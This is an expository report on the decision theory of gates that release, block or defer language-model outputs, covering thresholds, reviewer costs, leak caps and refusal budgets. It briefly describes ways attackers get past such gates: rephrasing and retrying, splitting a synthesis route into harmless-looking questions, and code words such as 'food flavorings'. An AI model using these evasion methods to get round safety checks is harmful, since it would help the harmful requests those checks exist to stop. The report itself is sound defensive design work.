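# Abstention and deferral in language model output gates: the decision theory

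## What an output gate decides

An output gate is a component that decides what happens to each of a language model's outputs before the user sees it. It can *release* the output to the user, *block* it and return a refusal or a harmless substitute, or *defer* the decision to a *reviewer*, which is either a person or a stronger model. Developers build gates from lists of banned phrases, small classifiers or second language models, often in combination. Some gates screen for harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and others screen for wrong ones, such as a misread patient record.

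Not every gate has all three actions. The output check in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, either releases a response or blocks it and substitutes a safe alternative. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) omits blocking. After an AI agent audits a patient's record, its verdict either goes through automatically or goes to a clinician.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *leak* releases a harmful or wrong output, and a *false block* withholds an acceptable one. A gate can avoid all leaks by blocking everything, or all false blocks by releasing everything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a computable gate can avoid both. If the model can produce any finite string, a perfect gate exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every string whether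 it breaks the policy. A list of banned phrasings is decidable, but a rule against outputs that would do harm when run as programs is not, and every computable gate for such a rule misjudges infinitely many strings.

The theorem has limited bearing on a working gate. It concerns the number of strings misjudged and gives no lower bound on the average error, so the infinitely many mistakes could all be on strings that no user ever elicits. Amer and colleagues' advice to policy writers still applies: they recommend specifying a tolerated error rate, under a given pattern of use and a given adversary, instead of demanding that a system never output some category of text.

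### The gate and the model behind it

Language models also refuse some requests on their own because developers train them to. These refusals come from the same weights as every other output and have no separate setting. Changing them reliably usually means retraining the model. A gate is a separate component with its own setting. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, say this separation is attractive because the model can stay broadly capable while its owner updates the filter as policies change.

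Trained refusal is also fragile. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites the weakness of current refusal training as the reason for adding classifiers, though its classifiers screen prompts, not outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards) held back from training. Without classifiers, the model refused 14% of the attempts. With one classifier on its inputs and another on its outputs, the system refused over 95%. The test used both classifiers together, so the gain cannot be attributed to the output gate alone.

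How the developer trains the model affects how well the gate works. Developers commonly fine-tune a model so that the filter rejects fewer of its outputs. Ball and Haupt argue that with an imperfect filter, this pushes outputs to just the safe side of the cutoff, where the filter makes most of its mistakes, both passing harmful outputs and rejecting safe ones. They instead rewarded models for producing outputs far from the cutoff, whether clearly safe or clearly unsafe. As judged by another language model, the outputs that passed the filter became less harmful for all four models tested and significantly more helpful for two.

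A gate's decision also depends on how much of the exchange it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the output would find little to flag, so the paper's system judges each output together with its prompt.

### Scores and thresholds

Most gates reduce their input to a *score*, a number that is higher the more harmful the output appears, and compare it with a *threshold*. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier computes a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts off the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold.

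The designer would like the score to be the *harm probability*, p, which is the probability that the output is harmful given everything the gate observes. A score is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of outputs scoring 0.2 are harmful. Many useful scores rank outputs in roughly the right order but are not calibrated, so a score of 0.2 might mean a harm probability of one in five or one in five thousand.

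With a single threshold, the gate blocks whatever scores at or above it and releases the rest. In practice, the scores of harmful and acceptable outputs overlap, so no threshold separates them without error. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful prompts in cybersecurity look very much like common and valuable defensive ones. Similarly, in chemistry, a question about purifying a solvent may come from a student or from someone who intends harm. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more harmful outputs but also more acceptable ones. Raising it releases more of both, so only a better score can reduce both kinds of error at once.

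Two rates describe the gate's errors at a given threshold. The *leak rate* is the share of harmful outputs that the gate releases, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it withholds. Neither rate depends on how common harmful outputs are, so the designer also needs the *base rate*, π, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful before gating.

### A chemistry assistant

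Suppose a chemistry assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in ten thousand. Its gate misses 10% of the harmful outputs and blocks 0.1% of the acceptable ones. Each day the gate blocks 90 harmful outputs and lets 10 through. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable outputs, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 daily blocks are correct.

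With L for the leak rate and F for the false-block rate, the general formula is

share of blocks that are right = π(1 − L) / [π(1 − L) + (1 − π)F]

The share of correct blocks is low because harmful outputs are rare. On a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, 99.9% of the blocks by the same gate, with the same two rates, would be correct, so a result from such a test set is a poor guide to performance on daily traffic. The share falls further if the model produces fewer harmful outputs. If refusal training cut them from 100 a day to 50 and the gate's two rates stayed the same, the gate would leak only 5 a day, but only about 4% of its blocks would be correct.

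The 8% also limits the threshold. If the score is calibrated, the blocked outputs have an average score of about 0.08, and since they all score at or above the threshold, it can be no higher than about 0.08. A designer who picks 0.5, to block only outputs that are more likely harmful than not, will get a very different gate.

Now suppose the designer lowers the threshold until the leak rate is 5%, and that this raises the false-block rate to 0.5%. These rates, like the first pair, are invented. The daily totals are below, with the two extremes for comparison.

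| Setting | Leaks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | no blocks |
| Original threshold | 10 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| Lower threshold | 5 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

At the original threshold, the gate withholds about 11 acceptable outputs for every leak it prevents. Lowering the threshold prevents five more leaks but withholds 800 more acceptable outputs for each. Releasing everything would produce far fewer errors than the original gate, 100 a day against 1,010, so a gate is justified only if a leak is worse than a false block. The best threshold depends on how much worse a leak is.

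Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 more a day here. Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05%, which would be 500 a day.

Anthropic publicly faced a version of this trade-off in 2026, with a gate on users' requests rather than on outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model with conservatively tuned safeguards that would sometimes catch harmless requests and that triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and later rewrote the rules separating allowed content from restricted content. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut biology "fallbacks", in which a less capable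 model answers the request, by about 85%. A fallback is closer to a softened block than to a deferral, since nobody reviews what the stronger model would have written. The 85% figure combines rightful and mistaken fallbacks, so it does not by itself give either error rate. The company also changed its definition of harm, which is different from changing the gate's threshold.

A gate that can defer needs two thresholds. It releases outputs that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and defers the rest. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes such a gate for prompts. A harm-scoring system called Jev blocks a prompt that scores 0.90 or more and lets it through unreviewed below 0.30. In the middle range, the language model writes its response, and Jev scores the response and blocks it at 0.50 or above. The best thresholds depend on the losses from releasing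 harmful outputs, blocking harmless ones and reviewing deferred ones. The *deferral band* is the range of harm probabilities in which deferring has the lowest expected loss.

### Two meanings of "abstain"

Researchers use *abstention* to mean declining to decide. In work on language models, the term has two meanings, depending on whose decision it is.

If the predictor is the model that answers the user, abstaining means withholding the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, counts replies such as "I don't know" and "I can't say" as abstentions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes abstention as refraining from a definitive answer when the model cannot reliably resolve the query.

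If the predictor is the gate's harm classifier, it can label an output "harmful" or "acceptable", or it can abstain, in which case the output goes to a reviewer. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studies this arrangement for user comments, using a toxicity classifier's uncertainty to help decide which comments human moderators read.

A user asks the chemistry assistant for the melting point of an obscure compound, and the model replies that it does not know. The model has abstained, and the gate releases that reply like any other harmless output. In response to another user, the model writes a synthesis route whose score falls between the two thresholds. The gate abstains by deferring to a chemist, who reads the route, and the user may well receive it in full an hour later. Withholding an answer leaves the user without it and requires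 no further decision, whereas deferring requires a second decision, which takes time and which the reviewer can get wrong.

The survey by Wen and colleagues covers both sides of this distinction. In their framework, the system abstains if the question is unanswerable, if the model's confidence in its response is too low, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values. A gate designer would call the refusal a block when a separate check on the finished response triggers it.

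### Where the theory comes from

The mathematics of abstention is much older than language models. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on how a classifier can trade errors against rejected cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the 1970 version of this *reject option*. Each rejection incurs a fixed loss, and the best classifier rejects a case whenever the expected loss of its best guess is greater.

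Errors and rejections are hard to weigh against each other when they come in different units, such as poisonings and minutes of a chemist's time. *Selective classification*, which El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced in 2010, doesn't require a common unit. It describes a classifier by its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides automatically, and its *selective risk*, the average loss on those cases. If the chemistry gate defers 2,000 of its million daily outputs, its coverage is 99.8%. The designer can cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss of each case, though the rule may randomize for cases exactly at the threshold.

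These formulations all leave out what happens to a case after the classifier rejects it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model that either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, using an objective that includes the decision-maker's errors. They named this *learning to defer* and showed that the reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example. When that loss varies, the model's own uncertainty is not enough to determine which cases it should pass on. For example, even if a model is bad at spotting one type of melanoma, keeping those cases may give better results if the doctor is worse at them.

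Abstention and deferral are now both applied to language models. Mao proposes deferring to larger or more specialised models to reduce false answers. Kramár and colleagues use a pair of thresholds on a classifier that uses little compute to select the prompts that a full language model should check. Chatrath and colleagues apply the approach to agents' finished work, and their clinical audits show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review its answers will need. Two agents were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases alone, but to meet the same 76% reliability target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of one agent's audits and 29.6% of the other's.

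## The cheapest rule for releasing, blocking or deferring

If a designer can put a cost on each kind of error and on a review, a few lines of algebra give the best thresholds. Let L be the cost of a leak, F the cost of a false block and D the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the user's wait. (L and F were error rates in the earlier formula but are costs from here on.) Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that the reviewer never errs, so deferring costs D whether or not the output is harmful. "Learning when to defer" drops the assumption that the reviewer never errs.

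### Deriving the thresholds

Take an output with harm probability p. Releasing it costs L if it is harmful, and blocking it costs F if it is acceptable. The expected costs of the three actions are

- release: pL
- block: (1 − p)F
- defer: D

The gate should take whichever action has the lowest expected cost.

Suppose first that the gate cannot defer. Blocking has a lower expected loss than releasing when (1 − p)F < pL, which rearranges to p > F/(L + F). If a leak and a false block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a leak is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001.

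With a reviewer, the gate can also defer. Releasing has a lower expected loss than deferring when pL < D, so the gate releases outputs with p below D/L. Blocking has a lower expected loss than deferring when (1 − p)F < D, so the gate blocks outputs with p above 1 − D/F. The deferral band lies between these thresholds.

The band exists only if D/L is less than 1 − D/F, which is the same as

D < LF/(L + F)

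The right-hand side is the most a perfect review can save. Without a reviewer, the expected loss from the better choice is highest at p = F/(L + F), where releasing and blocking both have an expected loss of LF/(L + F). A review that costs more than this is not worth buying for any output.

Each threshold depends on only two of the three costs. A designer who decides that leaks are ten times as costly as they had thought should divide the lower threshold by ten and leave the upper one alone, because the upper one depends only on the costs of a review and a false block.

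### Cheap and expensive reviews

If L = 1,000, F = 1 and D = 0.5, the gate releases outputs below 0.0005, blocks those above 0.5 and defers the rest. The table gives the expected losses for four outputs. Its last column shows the best action if D = 2.

| Harm probability | Release | Block | Defer | Cheapest at D = 0.5 | Cheapest at D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | release | release |
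| 0.002 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.5 | defer | block |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | defer | block |
| 0.6 | 600 | 0.4 | 0.5 | block | block |

Without a reviewer, this gate would block every output with p above about 0.001. Nearly the whole deferral band lies above that threshold, so the reviewer's main job is to release acceptable outputs that the gate would otherwise have blocked. Of ten outputs at p = 0.1, about nine are acceptable. The expected loss is 9 if the gate blocks all ten and 5 if it defers them to the reviewer.

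At D = 2 the upper threshold is 1 − 2 = −1, so the deferral band vanishes. The loss from blocking is at most 1, which is always less than the loss of 2 from a review, so the gate goes back to its single threshold of 1/1,001.

Even when a leak would be very harmful, review is worthwhile only if the loss from it is smaller than the loss from a false block, F, because blocking also prevents the leak and the loss from blocking is at most F. The limit on the loss from review, LF/(L + F), is always below F and approaches it as L grows (here it is 0.999).

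The next table prices the chemistry assistant's daily totals at its two thresholds and adds two gates that use a reviewer.

| Gate | Leaks | False blocks | Reviews | Daily cost at D = 0.5 | Daily cost at D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above the original threshold | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Block above the lower threshold | 5 | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defer between the two, block above the original | 5 | 1,000 | about 4,000 | about 8,000 | about 14,000 |
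| Defer everything above the lower threshold | 5 | 0 | about 5,100 | about 7,500 | about 15,200 |

When reviews are cheap, the two gates that defer cost less than the two that don't. The last gate could reduce its cost slightly more by blocking any output with p above 0.5 instead of deferring it. When reviews are expensive, the two gates that defer cost the most.

### Chow's rule

If a leak and a false block each have a loss of 1, the thresholds become D and 1 − D. The gate defers whenever the more likely verdict has a probability below 1 − D, and the deferral band exists only if D is below one half. This is the two-class case of the rejection rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With more classes, the classifier rejects a case when the most likely class has a probability below 1 − D.

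Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. A case at the threshold has an error probability of D, so at D = 0.2, rejecting 100 more borderline cases removes about 20 errors. Adding up these steps over all thresholds gives the error rate without labelled cases, provided the probabilities are right.

Wrongly releasing an output and wrongly blocking one rarely have equal costs, so Chow's symmetric rule is usually a poor guide for output gates. The rule defers when the verdict is uncertain, in a band centred on p = 0.5. With D = 0.2, it releases an output with p = 0.02, because that output is 98% certain to be acceptable. If a leak costs 1,000, that release has an expected cost of 20, forty times the 0.5 cost of a review.

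### A price, a cap or a floor

A designer who cannot put a number on the loss from a review can instead cap selective risk or set a floor on coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to a threshold on the *conditional risk*, the expected loss of the best available decision on a case. For a gate, this is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)F. As p goes from 0 to 1, the conditional risk rises from zero to LF/(L + F) and then falls back to zero. It crosses the threshold once while rising and once while falling, so one threshold on risk becomes two thresholds on p.

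If rejecting a case carries a fixed penalty, the threshold equals that penalty. With a cap or a floor, the best rule is also a threshold. Suppose a rule decides a case with a risk of 0.05 and rejects an equally common one with a risk of 0.01. Swapping them would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original rule was not the best. The best rule therefore decides cases in order of rising risk and stops at the limit.

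For example, suppose 1,000 outputs fall into three groups: 600 with a conditional risk of 0.01, 300 with 0.05 and 100 with 0.40. The designer caps selective risk at 0.02. Deciding only the first 600 gives an average risk of 0.01. Adding all 300 from the middle group raises it to about 0.023, which exceeds the cap, while adding 200 of them gives exactly 0.02. The best rule is therefore to decide every low-risk output, defer every high-risk output and decide each output in the middle group with probability two thirds.

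A coverage floor of 80% produces the same rule, because the groups of 600 and 200 cases together make up 80% of the total. A penalty of 0.05 per deferral is also consistent with it, because deciding and deferring then have the same expected loss for the middle group. The cutoff of 0.05 is well above the cap of 0.02 because the cutoff applies to individual cases and the cap applies to the average over decided cases. A system can therefore meet a promised selective risk of 2% even if some decided cases carry a higher risk.

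Randomising is useful here because many cases share the same risk at the boundary. With a fixed cutoff, the gate would decide either 600 outputs, which wastes coverage, or 900, which breaks the cap. If conditional risk varies continuously, almost no cases sit on the boundary and the designer can ignore it. If rejection carries a penalty, randomising is never necessary, since both choices at the boundary have the same expected loss. In practice, ties arise when scores are coarse. A language model that rates harm from 1 to 10 will give thousands of outputs the same score.

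A cap or a floor also works with a less informative score. Franc and colleagues showed that the score only needs to rank cases by conditional risk, and the designer can then tune the cutoff on data. But ranking outputs by harm probability, p, is different from ranking them by conditional risk. With L = 1,000 and F = 1, outputs at p = 0.0005 and p = 0.5 both have a conditional risk of 0.5. If the gate's score only ranks outputs by p, the designer has to tune two cutoffs.

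A cap on selective risk can also hide leaks. If the chemistry assistant released everything and the designer counted each error as a loss of 1, its selective risk would be only 0.01%, even though it leaked every harmful output. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, point out that, in general, pooled risk can be small while the error rate is large in a class that contributes few decisions. Designers can avoid this by giving leaks a much higher loss or by limiting the leak rate directly.

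### Capping the leak rate

Suppose the designer requires a leak rate of at most 5% and wants as few false blocks as possible. Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved the equivalent problem for statistical tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They compared the two kinds of error to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and left the balance between them to the investigator.

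Their result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed evidence is among harmful outputs than among acceptable ones. The best gate blocks outputs whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff set by the cap. If many outputs have a ratio equal to the cutoff, the gate may again have to randomise among them.

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a teaching note, explains the lemma in terms of marginal costs and benefits, and the same reasoning applies to a gate. When the gate blocks one more kind of output, the leak rate falls by that kind's share of all harmful outputs, and the false-block rate rises by its share of all acceptable ones. The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, so the ratio measures the reduction in leaks per unit of false blocking. A designer should block the kinds of output with the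 highest ratio first and stop on reaching the cap.

The cost-based rule has the same form. The odds that an output is harmful, p/(1 − p), equal its likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π). Blocking is cheaper than releasing when p/(1 − p) > F/L, which means when

likelihood ratio > (F/L) × (1 − π)/π

A leak cap that leads to a likelihood-ratio cutoff of t gives the same gate as setting L/F to (1 − π)/(πt). Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, describe this correspondence between costs and caps as one-to-one when the designer knows the true error rates.

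A cap on the leak rate implies a judgment about how much worse a leak is than a false block. For the chemistry assistant, lowering the threshold cut the leak rate from 10% to 5% and added about 800 false blocks for each leak prevented. If the score ranks outputs correctly, preventing each further leak requires more false blocks than the one before. A designer who caps the leak rate at 5% is therefore acting as if a leak were at least 800 times as bad as a false block, while one who settles for 10% is acting as if it were at most 800 times as bad.

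This equivalence depends on the base rate. If refusal training halves the number of harmful outputs, a 5% cap keeps the same likelihood-ratio cutoff, but lowering the threshold from the original setting now adds about 1,600 false blocks per leak prevented. A designer who assigns fixed losses to false blocks and leaks would therefore block less.

A cap on the false-rejection rate can substantially increase expected loss if it is set without regard to the losses from each kind of error. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (Pavon, 2015) compares a test with a conventional 5% cap to the test that minimises expected loss, using two normal distributions. When the loss from a false rejection was about 20 times that from a miss, the capped test had an expected loss of 1.36, against 0.81 for the loss-minimising test. When the ratio was about 2.7, the two tests had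 almost the same expected loss, because the loss-minimising false-rejection rate was 6.7%, close to the cap. Pavon advises letting the losses determine the error rate whenever they are known.

The costs of errors are often unknown. Li and colleagues say that it is ethically impossible to state the cost of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. A cap on the error rate lets a designer proceed without that number, but meeting the cap with a trained classifier and limited data is still difficult. In simulations, Li and colleagues tuned the cost ratio until the error rate measured on held-out data was below 10%, but in the worst setting the true rate exceeded 10% in 82.5% of runs. "Certifying a leak rate from a finite sample" deals with this problem.

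A designer may also want to cap both error rates. Used alone, one of the chemistry assistant's two thresholds gives 10% leaks and 0.1% false blocks, and the other gives 5% and 0.5%. No single threshold at or between these two keeps leaks to 5% and false blocks to 0.1%, but deferring the 4,000 or so outputs between them meets both caps. Rava and Gang proved that the rule that defers least under two caps again has two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, or equivalently on p, with randomisation at the boundaries if necessary. If some gate can meet both caps without deferring, the two thresholds coincide.

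Rava and Gang also tested their method on data about criminal reoffending, with a target of 25% for both error rates. A standard classifier that had to decide every case typically met the target for one error rate but missed it by a wide margin for the other. Their method, which could leave cases undecided, typically met the target for both.

The meaning of such caps depends on the denominator. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, divide the errors in each class by all the cases in that class. Rava and Gang divide them by only the cases that the classifier decided. If a gate receives 100 harmful outputs, releases 5, blocks 15 and defers 80, its leak rate is 5% by the first measure and 25% by the second. The 5% is the share of harmful outputs that reaches users if the reviewer catches all the deferred ones. The 25% better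 describes how reliable the gate is when it acts alone, and a gate cannot lower it merely by deciding very few cases.

Caps can be brittle when the designer has only a limited set of rules to choose from. Kalan and colleagues constructed a case in which every available rule strictly below both caps defers everything, although a rule exactly at the caps would defer nothing. They avoid this by allowing a little slack in the caps or by randomising between rules.

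### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the gate has the true harm probability, p, but in practice it has only an estimate. With L = 1,000, F = 1 and D = 0.5, wrongly blocking an output that belongs in the deferral band adds at most 0.5 to the expected loss compared with reviewing it, while wrongly releasing one can add hundreds. For example, if the true probability is 0.002 and the gate estimates 0.0004, it releases the output at an expected loss of 2, four times the loss from a review. An error of only 0.0016 is enough to cause this, so the gate needs to be most accurate about very small probabilities.

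Estimation errors also undermine the claim that a single threshold on risk is best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the class probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that thresholding a trained predictor's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is already the best possible one, and that they trained a separate rejection rule alongside the predictor. Thresholds computed from the formulas are therefore a starting point for a gate and need to be checked against labelled outputs.

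Treating L and D as fixed is another simplification. A leaked recipe for a nerve agent is much worse than a leaked recipe for a stink bomb, so two outputs with the same p can call for different actions. The same algebra applies if the designer replaces pL with the expected harm from releasing the particular output. If the nerve-agent recipe has L = 1,000,000 and D is still 0.5, the gate should release such an output only when p is below 0.0000005. In practice, that means never releasing it without review. D can also vary. A longer review queue makes every user wait longer, so D rises with the number of deferrals, and the gate can no longer treat each output separately.

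The rule also treats outputs one at a time. This causes problems when one decision changes what happens next, or when several outputs together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Statistical dependence alone is not a problem, because expected losses add up even when errors cluster. An attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 64%. The derivation assigned zero loss to blocking a harmful output, which leaves out the chance that the next attempt gets through. An attacker can also split a synthesis route into ten questions, each with a harmless-looking answer. A gate that scores each answer separately may release all ten, even though each decision is correct given its own estimate of p.

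## Setting the costs of leaks and false blocks

The thresholds derived above depend on L and F, which somebody has to choose. Gate tests measure error rates, so it helps to write the expected cost in terms of them. For a gate that only releases or blocks, the expected cost per output is

πL × leak rate + (1 − π)F × false-block rate

For the chemistry assistant's original threshold, with L = 1,000 and F = 1, the expected cost per output is 0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 1 × 0.001, or about 0.011. At a million outputs a day, that gives the daily cost of 11,000 in the earlier table.

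### Weights on error rates

Developers often minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates instead. Each weight then has to cover both how bad an error is and how often the gate has a chance to make it. With a weight of w on the leak rate and v on the false-block rate, the sum ranks gates in the same order as the expected cost if

L/F = (w/v) × (1 − π)/π

Kramár and colleagues chose such weights for a gate that checks prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The gate uses *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, then kept the version and threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They put a weight of 5 on the rate of missed attacks, 50 on the rate of false alarms for ordinary traffic, and 2 on the rate of false alarms for hard benign cases, such as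 a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

These weights apply to error rates, so they don't imply that one false alarm on an ordinary prompt is ten times as bad as one missed attack. The relative cost of single errors also depends on how rare attacks are. The validation data contained one set of attacks and one set of ordinary prompts, so only the weights of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms affected the threshold. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, L/F is (5/50) × 9,999, which makes a missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 is an attack, it is only about 10 times as bad.

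The meaning of the weight of 2, which affected only the test scores, also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If ordinary benign prompts outnumber hard ones by 25 to one, a false alarm on either kind counts as equally bad. If the ratio is 1,000 to one, a false alarm on a hard prompt, such as a security professional's question, counts as 40 times as bad as one on an ordinary prompt.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it because the probes missed so many. The table shows test results for the kind of probe they chose for further experiments. The rewritten attacks are ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story.

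| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary prompts flagged | Short hard benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 42.46% |
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.01% | 16.71% | 69.61% |

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, lowering the weight from 5 to 1 avoids about 4,900 false alarms per million ordinary prompts and misses about eight more short attacks, or roughly 600 false alarms avoided per extra missed attack. The weights of 1 and 5 imply L/F ratios of 200 and 1,000. A designer whose ratio is 200 would accept this trade, and one whose ratio is 1,000 would refuse it. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the weights also determined which of the 100 trained versions the researchers kept.

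The weights can also change which classifier has the lower overall error. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifiers that return a verdict with no threshold to adjust. Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 14.09% of short hard benign prompts, while Pro missed 16.01% and flagged 6.71%. With a weight of 5 on missed attacks, the overall error was 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, but with a weight of 1 it was 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro.

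### What common defaults imply

Choosing a threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the designer never considers costs. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, developers typically use a threshold of 0.5. If the score is calibrated on real traffic, this threshold treats a leak and a false block as equally bad. For two of the three safeguard models in the benchmark's threshold test, a threshold of about 0.1 gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 does not include L or F, so the threshold that maximizes it may not minimize expected cost.

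*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two other thresholds for guardrail classifiers. One maximises the Youden index, which minimises the unweighted sum of the two error rates. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier misses none of them, however many false blocks result. One mislabelled example can move this second threshold a long way.

| Way of setting the threshold | L/F if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | L/F if 1 in 100 is harmful |
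|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on a score calibrated to real traffic | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of 1 on misses and 50 on false alarms | about 200 | about 2 |
| Weights of 5 on misses and 50 on false alarms | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Equal weights on the two error rates | about 10,000 | about 100 |

A score calibrated on a test set that is half harmful belongs in the bottom row, even with a threshold of 0.5. On that set, a score of 0.5 means that the evidence is equally probable for harmful and acceptable outputs. If the true base rate is one in 10,000, an output with that score has only a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives a similar warning about medical tests. When researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to sample, the sample proportions must not be used as the prevalence in the population.

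### Refusal budgets

Many developers first set a *refusal budget*, a cap on the share of traffic that the gate may refuse, and then catch as much harm as the cap allows. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2025 with three caps on false positives for their input and output classifiers combined. The classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The cap for single-turn WildChat queries was a false-positive rate of 5%.

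Cunningham and colleagues used the same budget of 0.1% on WildChat for several systems. The systems they tuned this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. A shared budget makes systems easier to compare. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to one that judged each output together with its prompt. The second rate is less than half the first, and a difference in how much each system was allowed to refuse cannot explain the gap, because both had the same budget.

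A budget requires no estimate of L or of the base rate, but like a leak cap it implies a cost ratio. Suppose the chemistry assistant has a budget of 0.1% false blocks, which gives the original threshold and a 10% leak rate. Raising the budget to 0.5% would cost about 800 false blocks for each leak prevented, and the designer declines. Suppose also that cutting it to 0.05% would avoid 500 false blocks a day and leak four more harmful outputs, or 125 false blocks avoided per leak, and the designer declines that too. These choices fit any L/F between 125 and 800. With smaller and smaller changes, the range narrows to

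L/F = (1 − π)/π × (rise in false-block rate ÷ fall in leak rate)

The same condition can be expressed geometrically. On a plot of the share of harmful outputs caught against the false-block rate, all gates with equal expected cost lie on a straight line. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the line's slope, which in this report's notation is (F/L) × (1 − π)/π. Expected cost is lowest at the threshold where the gate's curve has that slope.

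As with a leak cap, the implied ratio changes with the base rate. If a wave of attacks raises the share of harmful outputs to one in 1,000, the threshold set by the budget stays the same, but the range for L/F falls to about 12 to 80.

If the refusal budget is measured on live traffic, correct blocks also count against it. If 1% of outputs are harmful and the gate may refuse only 0.1% of traffic, it must leak at least 90% of the harmful outputs. Measuring refusals on a fixed collection such as WildChat avoids this.

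Coarse scores make a budget hard to use in full. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) capped the share of legitimate inputs that trigger an intervention, in tasks such as phishing screening. Some of its language-model scores took only 10 or 11 distinct values. With so few possible thresholds, a gate may have to either exceed its budget or leave most of it unused.

Without a budget, a gate can refuse a large share of traffic. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to paid attackers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If one exchange in 10,000 was harmful, the prototype refused about 4,400 exchanges for each harmful one. The researchers had put robustness first and described the refusal rate as impractical.

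### Costs that differ between harms

L depends on the kind of harm, as with the nerve-agent and stink-bomb recipes. In Time's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses.

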